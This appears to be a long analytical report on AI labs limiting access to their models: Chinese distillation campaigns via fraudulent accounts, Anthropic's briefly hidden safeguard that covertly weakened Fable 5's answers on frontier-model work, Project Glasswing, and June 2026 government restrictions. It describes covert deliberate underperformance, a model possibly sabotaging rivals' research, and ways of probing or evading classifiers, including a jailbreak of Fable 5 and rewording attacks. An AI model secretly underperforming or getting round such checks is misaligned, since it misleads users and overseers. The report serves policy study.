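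Account checks are the second defence. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says copiers exploited most often. These checks work better against single fake accounts than against networks of them. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers. New accounts replaced those that Anthropic closed.

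A single prompt often looks harmless, so classifiers look for patterns across requests, such as thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one skill, or accounts that share payment methods and coordinate their activity. False alarms are hard to avoid when most customers are honest. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to people trying to copy a model, and a classifier catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. It then flags 950 copiers and about 5,000 ordinary customers, so five in six flagged accounts are innocent. Looking for coordination between accounts lowers that share, because ordinary customers rarely share a payment card with hundreds of other accounts. Toner (2026) told US senators that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

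The treatment of flagged customers matters as much as the error rate. Fable 5 tells users when a distillation classifier has passed their request to the weaker model. In September 2026, three US security agencies suggested that labs respond more harshly, by subtly altering their answers to suspected copiers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objected that every false positive would give an ordinary customer worse answers with no way to find out. That objection is strong because customers who know about a mistake can appeal or switch suppliers. Anthropic had just tried the hidden approach on a different category of request, frontier model development, and had to back down.

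### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI was the first to complain that year, telling the House of Representatives' committee on China on February 12 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo, accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that disguised where the requests came from.

On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a June 10 letter to two senators, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model* (Avcioglu, 2026).

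The last column below shows the estimated cost of the exchanges at list price, assuming 2,000 output tokens per exchange and $25 per million output tokens, about the price of Claude Opus in June 2026. It excludes the cost of the prompts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it sought, by Anthropic's account | Rough list price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, avoiding censored topics | $7,500 |
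| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | $170,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools | $650,000 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning, long tasks | $1.4 million |

Even if exchanges were ten times longer, Alibaba's bill would be about $14 million, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. Higher prices would therefore do little to stop distillation unless ordinary customers paid them too. Alibaba's alleged traffic ran through almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, or about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer can produce that many, so a per-account limit would not have caught it.

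Anthropic got its clearest view of a distillation campaign from MiniMax's, because it noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that distillation formed "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They said Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that the agencies counted 18 American models among Moonshot's sources. The agencies also disputed the reported $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek's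 training run, because that figure leaves out the data it had acquired by distillation. On the Chinese state's role, they said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

### The Chinese defence

Chinese officials told American officials in Chengdu in July that distillation is a standard technique, Reuters reported. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the September advisory an attack on China's development in AI. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-run *Global Times* that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

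The defence is right that distillation is legitimate and widely used. Anthropic itself says so, and adds that frontier labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. American labs also trained on other people's writing, often without permission, and some of those writers are suing them. But the defence doesn't address the fake accounts. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false names to get past a ban is deceiving the seller, whereas one that buys answers openly and trains on them may break a contract that no court would enforce. Lambert draws a similar line. If Chinese labs merely pay for Claude and use its answers, he has little sympathy for American labs that want the government to act. His view would change if the Chinese labs were breaking safeguards to extract hidden reasoning.

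Chinese developers also seem unsure where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of training data begins. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that several had asked their industry regulator to clarify this.

### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. ChinaTalk's rough estimate of distillation's effect falls between the two views.

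Lambert thinks distillation has a real effect, but a smaller one than the accusations imply. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to perhaps 300 million tokens, against the nearly 15 trillion it used to pretrain its V3 model. He adds in *How distillation is used today* that Chinese labs cannot afford to use a model as expensive as Fable as a teacher throughout reinforcement learning, and that it would not help much if they could. But comparing volume understates the value of good examples; the Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 examples were worth training on.

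Distillation probably matters most to labs that lack other sources of data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, based on visits to Chinese labs, argues that independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax distill because they are desperate for good data, while labs inside large technology groups can use data from their parent company's users. It notes that Anthropic had not publicly caught any of the large groups distilling. The Alibaba letter, which became public later, weakens this distinction if Anthropic's account is correct.

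It is hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic's account is correct. Anthropic said it traced the February campaigns "with high confidence" using network addresses, request records and, in some cases, reports from other companies, but it did not publish that evidence. Lambert complains that its claims are "not transparent enough" to be fully believable, and that it has not explained why it cannot prevent the behaviour. Outsiders can't tell how much of the traffic broke through safeguards rather than being ordinary paid use, or what share of any Chinese model's training data came from Claude. Without that share, nobody can settle whether distillation explains most or only a small part of the Chinese labs' progress. The agencies' advisory supports Anthropic's account, but some of the advisory's evidence may come from the same companies.

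### The cost to academics and open-weight developers

Contract bans on distillation can deter people even when they are not enforced. In 2023 researchers at Stanford built a small model, Alpaca, by training Meta's Llama on answers from an OpenAI model. Many open datasets were later made the same way. OpenAI did not sue the researchers, but Lambert recalls that American academics and builders of open models "used to greatly worry" about the ban. A university's lawyers or a start-up's investors may see a legal risk even if nobody has sued yet. One reason Henderson and Lemley give for leaving such terms unenforceable is that they discourage good-faith research.

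A Western developer can lawfully train on the outputs of a Chinese open-weight model if its licence allows it. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Chinese labs allegedly copy from Claude and GPT without permission and publish their weights. Western developers then train lawfully on the Chinese models' outputs because they may not train on those of the American models. Sequoia invests in AI companies, but the point doesn't depend on its interests. An American open-weight developer that obeys the bans can therefore learn from the best models only indirectly, while a Chinese company that ignores them can do so directly.

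The White House has partly accepted the argument. Michael Kratsios, its science adviser, accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in April 2026, but LawAI quotes him calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of building open models. In June, Anthropic asked senators for penalties on developers who run distillation campaigns. Henderson and Lemley also prefer legislation to private contracts, but want it to distinguish harmful uses of AI from good ones. Penalizing developers for using fake accounts and breaking safeguards would not affect a project like Alpaca, but penalizing them for training on a competitor's outputs would give the labs' contract terms the legal force they may now lack.

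## Claude Fable 5 and the limits on frontier model development

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with a launch announcement and a system card. The announcement described classifiers, separate AI systems that screen each request, for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic wrote that all three classifiers would openly pass flagged requests to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8.

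Section 1.5 of the 319-page card described a fourth restriction, which the announcement left out. It covered work on building frontier language models. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself instead of using a fallback, but it would deliberately answer less well than it could, without telling the user. Readers found the passage within hours. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced interventions that users could not see.

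### How the hidden safeguard worked

Anthropic gave three examples of the work it wanted to hinder. One was building pretraining pipelines, the software that prepares text and feeds it to a model. Another was distributed training infrastructure, which splits a training run across thousands of chips and coordinates them. The last was designing accelerators, the chips that do the calculations.

It also named three methods of weakening the answers:

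- **Prompt modification** changes the text of a request before the model reads it, for example by adding an instruction to keep the answer general.
- **Steering vectors** change the model's internal values while it works. If *h* is the list of numbers at one layer of the model, the developer replaces it with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is a direction associated with some trait and *α* sets how hard to push. Developers often find *v* by running the model on prompts that show the trait and prompts that don't, then subtracting one average from the other.
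- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters alone. A 4,096 × 4,096 block of parameters holds about 16.8 million numbers. A typical add-on, built from two thin matrices, might hold 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many, so the developer can cheaply switch it on for some requests only.

Anthropic gave these as examples and did not specify which it used or how much weaker the answers would be. According to the original text quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it expected Claude to remain helpful and to behave almost normally except on frontier model development.

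It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still have been large. If they used Claude as heavily as the average customer, the safeguard would have affected at least 30 percent of their requests. They probably used it more heavily, which would make the share smaller.

Anthropic gave a safety reason and a contractual one for the limits. It worried about speeding up developers whose models would carry similar risks to its own but who might lack equally good safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe those risks were. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit would hold back the people most willing to ignore the terms. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic later clarified it mainly had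 foreign adversaries in mind.

### The reversal

Anthropic backed down on Wednesday, June 10. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company also apologised. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

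The restriction itself stayed. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Mowshowitz gave the reversal an A+ for speed and the explanation a B−, because he wanted Anthropic to take more responsibility for the error and explain how it happened.

Anthropic published a revised card on June 11 with a list of the changes. Section 1.5 now differs from the original as follows:

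| | Card of June 9 | Card of June 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who answers a flagged request | Fable 5, with its effectiveness reduced | Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's apps; by default, nobody in the API |
| What the user learns | Nothing | Which model answered, or why the API refused |
| Expected reach | About 0.03 percent of traffic, in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations | No estimate |
| Work that Anthropic expected to be unaffected | The vast majority of coding | The vast majority of AI development and research |
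| Recent models' ability to speed up their own development | Given as a reason | Not mentioned |

The revised card makes a stronger promise to AI researchers. The original card's claim was only about coding in general, so it would have been true even if the safeguard had affected most AI researchers. But the revised card includes no number that researchers could hold Anthropic to.

Anthropic also edited a passage in its assessment of alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against the intentions of the people it works for. The passage covers whether Claude might undermine research at other well-resourced AI developers. Anthropic counts its limits on rivals' use as a mitigating factor, because they give Claude fewer chances to harm rivals' work. It deleted a footnote on the alignment properties of models running the hidden safeguard because the footnote was no longer relevant. Mowshowitz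 noticed a tension in the passage even after the change. The tension was sharper in the original, when Anthropic was assessing the risk that Claude might covertly harm rivals' research while planning to make Claude covertly less useful for that research. Weakening answers is much milder than sabotage, but a rival's engineers would struggle to tell the two apart.

### Why a hidden filter can be narrower

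Anthropic's explanation, which Willison reproduced, was that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

Suppose an engineer at a banned lab wants help with training code, and one rewording in twenty gets past the filter. If blocks are visible, she can have a program send rewordings until one succeeds, which takes twenty requests on average. If the filter quietly weakens answers, she has to judge from their quality whether it caught her. Say the full-strength model solves a share *p*₁ of her test tasks and the weakened one a share *p*₂. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, she needs about

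*n* = 7.85 · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs of each wording. If the weakening lowers her success rate from 60 to 50 percent, *n* is about 385, and testing twenty rewordings takes about 7,700 runs. If it lowers the rate to 30 percent, *n* is only about 40. A hidden safeguard that really hinders a rival is therefore much easier to detect than one that hinders it slightly.

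A visible filter has to catch most rewordings, so it must flag anything that looks like a real target. Few requests are real targets, so even a small error rate makes most flags false alarms, as with the distillation classifiers. The figures below are illustrative and assume that 3 in every 10,000 requests are real attempts to build a rival frontier model.

| Filter | Harmless requests it wrongly flags | Real targets caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
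| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden and narrow | 0.01 percent | 2 | 1 | 2 in 3 |
| Visible and broad | 0.3 percent | 3 | 30 | 1 in 11 |
| Visible, after improvement | 0.05 percent | 3 | 5 | 3 in 8 |

The hidden filter flags 0.03 percent of requests, the same as Anthropic's estimate, and the broad visible filter flags eleven times as many. Judged by the number of flags alone, the hidden filter looks much better for customers.

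Mowshowitz agreed that secretly weakening answers was the most user-friendly option if only the outputs mattered, but still thought it unacceptable. He argued that openly downgrading 0.3 percent of requests does less harm than leaving people who make 3 percent of queries, at 10 or 50 percent of organisations, suspecting that Claude is weakening its answers. His percentages are guesses, but his argument doesn't depend on them, because a customer who suspects hidden weakening has to check everything. A visible filter is also easier to improve, since customers can report its mistakes.

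### What a fallback costs

Users who fall back to Opus 4.8 still get a strong model, but they lose the most on difficult programming. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, which tests software changes against the standards of real projects, Fable 5 scored 29.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of more ordinary software tasks, they scored 80 and 69.2.

Anthropic also has a test closer to the restricted work, in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. In the June re-run, Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, averaged a speed-up of 69.6 times. Opus 4.8 averaged 32.6 times, less than its predecessor Opus 4.7, because it usually stopped after one round of improvements. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so a user could recover some of the lost speed-up by telling it to keep going.

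Most programmers would lose much less. Fable 5 scored 0.3 points below Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model works through a computer's command line, Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent and Mythos 5 scored 88.0, although a safeguard sent about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts to Opus 4.8 partway through. These results include all of Fable 5's classifiers, so they don't isolate the effect of the one for frontier development.

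### What researchers reported

Frontier development is hard to separate from other AI research, particularly safety research. Researchers who study how training shapes a model's behaviour have to train models, often with the same kinds of software that frontier labs use. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have to run and modify it at a low level. Some safety and interpretability researchers held off using Fable 5 because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the hidden safeguard.

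Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he could not trust the best model in the world in his own field. He also asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did for biology. A day later, Anthropic adopted almost exactly that approach. Lambert praised the quick change but thought it did not fully restore trust.

Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the limits would hurt people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Much of his complaint concerns the biology classifier, which at launch sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. A researcher training a model on medical data could be affected by both the classifier and the limits on model development.

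Engadget described a broader range of affected tasks than Anthropic did, including debugging AI code and optimising neural network design, and said users worried that they had paid for weakened answers. It also reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the restriction in the model's documentation. Anthropic had disclosed it, but evidently where readers could easily miss it.

Mowshowitz saw many confident claims on Twitter that the safeguard affected far more than 0.03 percent of requests. Users could not see when the safeguard was active, so they could verify neither these claims nor Anthropic's figure. The claims are good evidence that researchers lost confidence in Fable 5's answers about AI, but weak evidence that the safeguard had weakened many of those answers in the day or so before Anthropic promised to replace it.

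After the change, users could see the errors. One user asked Fable 5 to check doubtful mathematics in a machine-learning preprint, but Opus 4.8 answered instead and did the work well. Mowshowitz found that he could not ask Fable 5 about its own system card. Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the model's safeguards as a whole "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

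### The model's own welfare

Anthropic also examined whether the hidden safeguard was bad for Claude. Its system cards assess model welfare, while leaving open whether a model has experiences or preferences that matter morally. Section 7.6 of the Fable 5 card describes two concerns.

Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with signs of distress. Anthropic compared this to "answer thrashing", in which an earlier model had gone back and forth between answers. It then tracked distress through the model's visible behaviour and probes of its internal state, and found that the launched safeguard caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without it. Whether or not a model can suffer, interfering with it as it reasons can damage more than the targeted ability, so the developer has to keep the interference mild or risk failures that users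 would notice.

The other concern was that the safeguard might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed the models. Mythos 5 raised several objections, and Anthropic reported that it had resolved the central ones before launch. Mythos 5 prefers the visible fallback to the hidden safeguard, though it still has some concerns. Such interviews are hard to interpret because training shapes what a model says about itself. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

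### A model below the threshold

Anthropic restricted Fable 5 because the model could speed up rival labs, but concluded in the same card that the model fell short of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Mowshowitz thought this suggested a tension, or that something was missing from the account.

The two positions are compatible because the threshold is very high. A rival could gain a lot from a model that neither replaces a whole research staff nor doubles the pace of progress, and the follower in the earlier two-lab illustration gained from such a model.

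Anthropic's evidence about where Mythos 5 helps also fits the restriction. Anthropic found that the model helped mainly with engineering rather than research judgement, and pretraining pipelines and training infrastructure are largely engineering. In a test of optimising low-level code, Mythos 5 made a program run 431 times faster. Anthropic considers a speedup of 300 times equivalent to 40 hours of human effort.

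The reconciliation has a weakness because the threshold does not capture partial acceleration of Anthropic's own research. If such acceleration is dangerous enough to justify limiting other labs, Anthropic should also worry about it in its own work. The original card drew attention to this by citing recent models' ability to accelerate their own development. Anthropic removed that sentence along with the hidden safeguard and did not explain why.

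The gap between the model's effect and the threshold has since narrowed, going by METR's October estimate of Anthropic's pace. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's November decision that the new model did not cross the threshold, arguing that nobody could be confident of this given METR's estimate. If he is right, the case for limiting both rivals' use and Anthropic's own is stronger than it was in June.

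### The restriction since June

Later in June a US government order took Fable 5 offline, but Anthropic had restored it by July 1, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The limit on frontier development returned with it. The help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* covers both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. It describes a "narrow set" of restricted tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and writing kernels (the small, fast programs that do the calculations on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. The page no longer lists pretraining pipelines as an example, though Anthropic has not announced that it allows them.

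The classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. If a researcher asks an innocent question about a paper on training infrastructure, the paper's contents could therefore trigger a block. After a block in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

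Software that uses the API gets a refusal labelled "frontier_llm". Anthropic acknowledges in its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, that harmless machine-learning work can trigger this refusal. Developers can have a weaker model answer automatically instead. After a fallback, the API may send later requests in the conversation straight to that model for about an hour, so the customer doesn't pay repeatedly for the same refusal.

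Anthropic charges customers for these refusals even when Fable 5 has produced no output. The charge applies to refusals involving frontier development, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but not cybersecurity. Anthropic says this disrupts large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge is a weak deterrent for short requests. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a thousand probes of 2,000 tokens each cost $20. Attaching 100,000 tokens of code to each probe raises the total to about $1,000, still a small sum for a rival lab. Academics whose work triggers the classifier pay the same rates.

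Anthropic justifies charging by citing its low error rate. By September it listed frontier development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. If that is right, the broad visible filter it thought necessary in June became more precise within three months, and the hidden safeguard had avoided only a temporary problem. However, Anthropic gives no figures, and false positives don't include everyone the filter blocks unnecessarily. In the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives, for the cybersecurity classifiers, as uses that a classifier is not intended to block. By that definition, refusing a university group's request for help with distributed training counts as a correct block, even if the group has no plan to compete with Anthropic.

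Cybersecurity and biology researchers in this position can apply to Anthropic for verified access. The help pages describe no equivalent programme for AI research and suggest only that users send feedback.

Anthropic has also extended the restriction to a cheaper model, Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has a similar classifier for a small set of tasks and falls back to Opus 5, which has no such classifier. Anthropic therefore lets anyone use Opus 5 for work it would not let them do with Opus 5.5, which gives a rough idea of where it now draws the line.

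It is less clear whether these limits apply to Fable 5.2, released on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) highlights the model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60 percent and biology blocks about 40 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The help page on frontier development names Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 but not Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 probably has a classifier too, since Opus 5.5 has one.

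Anthropic has probably added another method, the limit during training that Hetzscholdt reported for Fable 5.2. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz quotes a report that the early version METR received for testing was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released. Limiting an ability in training avoids the problems of both filters, because a block can't reveal what the model never learned and no classifier can mistake a student for a rival lab. But the limit applies to everybody who uses the released model, and it is even harder for customers to notice than a fallback because they have no stronger version to compare it with.

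It is unclear whether other labs have followed. OpenAI's "High" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra gives it a similar reason to restrict that use. Another lab could run a classifier like Anthropic's without announcing it prominently, and customers would be unlikely to notice if it silently weakened answers.

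## Models and findings kept for chosen customers or inside the lab

The limit on Fable 5 covers only certain requests, and anyone may still buy the model. Labs have also kept whole models for vetted customers or their own staff, and they no longer publish much of the research they once would have. These practices can leave rival developers further behind than a ban would, even though they don't single rivals out.

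### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. It limited access to a group of technology and security companies under the name Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

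Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and offered up to $100 million in credits.

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model whose skill at hacking came from its skill at programming. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, could therefore use Anthropic's best coding model nine weeks before the public got a model of that class. They had it for defensive security work, and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models. OpenAI and Meta are not among the eleven partners.

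On June 2 Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the main criterion was how much damage an attack on the organisation's software could do. Anthropic estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* notes that Anthropic chose whom to invite. The criterion easily admits large cloud companies but almost certainly excludes start-ups that train language models.

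In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic settled for safeguards that were strong but imprecise. It later acknowledged that it had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless security requests so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

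### Applying for access

Security workers can now apply for access without waiting for an invitation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, which cover the Mythos models and recent versions of Opus and Sonnet:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
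| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access must run background checks and prove its expertise, for example with security certifications or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. Anthropic decides on applications for the first two tiers itself and reviews those for the third with the US government. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days.

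An earlier version of the page, also titled *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), listed the factors that could lead Anthropic to refuse an organisation: whether Anthropic can verify it, whether its work is defensive, whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, and the risk that somebody could compel access under the laws where it operates. The last factor could exclude every Chinese AI company, though it doesn't mention China. Glasswing members move into the top tier and need no new approval for current models, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep the access they got by invitation.

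The tiers now hold back much less than they did in April. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model open only to vetted security teams and life scientists, at $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy. On a test of scientific tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent. A rival lab outside the programme therefore loses abilities in cybersecurity and biology but very little general research help. The drawback for a rival inside the programme is that Anthropic by default keeps Mythos users' inputs and outputs for 30 days.

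Anthropic also sells the output of a restricted model without giving customers direct access to it. In August 2026 its own product, Claude Security, began scanning customers' code with Mythos 5 and returning a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Customers never prompt the model, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer because misuse is most likely when an attacker can steer the model directly. Selected partners also began building Mythos 5 into their security tools, but in October Anthropic was still not reviewing other firms' applications for products built on the restricted models. By December it accepted applications only for defensive products whose customers cannot prompt the model. Anthropic thus had a head start of at least several weeks over the security companies it had not selected, which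 it both supplies and competes with.

OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cybersecurity models only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Liu, a blogger who joined both companies' schemes, calls OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber similar to Anthropic's scheme in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that when OpenAI judged in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, it planned to sell the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

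### The government's restrictions in June 2026

For a few weeks in June 2026, the US government decided who could use two labs' newest models. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary process in which federal officials would vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials had not finished working out that process when they acted against Anthropic on June 12, three days after it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

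The US government used export controls, which let it restrict what foreigners can obtain. The directive barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, even inside the United States. Albergotti (2026) pointed out in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that this included many of Anthropic's own employees. The order therefore restricted access inside the lab, unlike a lab's own limits on its customers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

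The officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic responds in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which no American order can withdraw, and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5.

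Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and reached the same conclusion. He told reporters that if the administration wanted to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do", according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

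David Sacks, co-leader of Trump's council of technology advisers, said that Anthropic had put its consumer model ahead of safety. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, Amodei argued in three phone calls with officials that the bypass was too minor to count as a jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards, but he did not persuade them. Officials could reasonably worry that safeguards that had failed on something harmless would later fail on something dangerous. But Stamos and Anthropic have the better argument about the flaws described in Amazon's report, because blocking Fable 5 did not hinder an attacker who could use another model.

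On June 26, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, only customers approved by the government could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20 such customers, and OpenAI did not name them. The company said the model did not cross its own risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking. It accepted the limit as temporary but objected to making such a process "the long-term default".

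Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was choosing company by company. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*. Her criticism holds even if both decisions were right. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a national security risk, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, so the June 12 order could have been a punishment, but OpenAI's similar treatment suggests a broader policy. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a lab lost weeks of sales because of its model or its politics.

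On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside them and a share of its computing power.

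Anthropic also began drafting a standard for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work an attack still needs and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. A common standard would make orders like the one on June 12 easier to predict, but the companies drafting it include some of the industry's largest, and smaller developers may have to accept what they write.

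### Models for the lab's own use

Every lab has models that the public cannot buy, if only because testing takes time, and some never go on sale. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Its staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to sell. Model 2 gave Anthropic a modest advantage over the public. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic judged the improvement from Mythos 5 to Model 2 to be smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which he considers equal to several ordinary releases.

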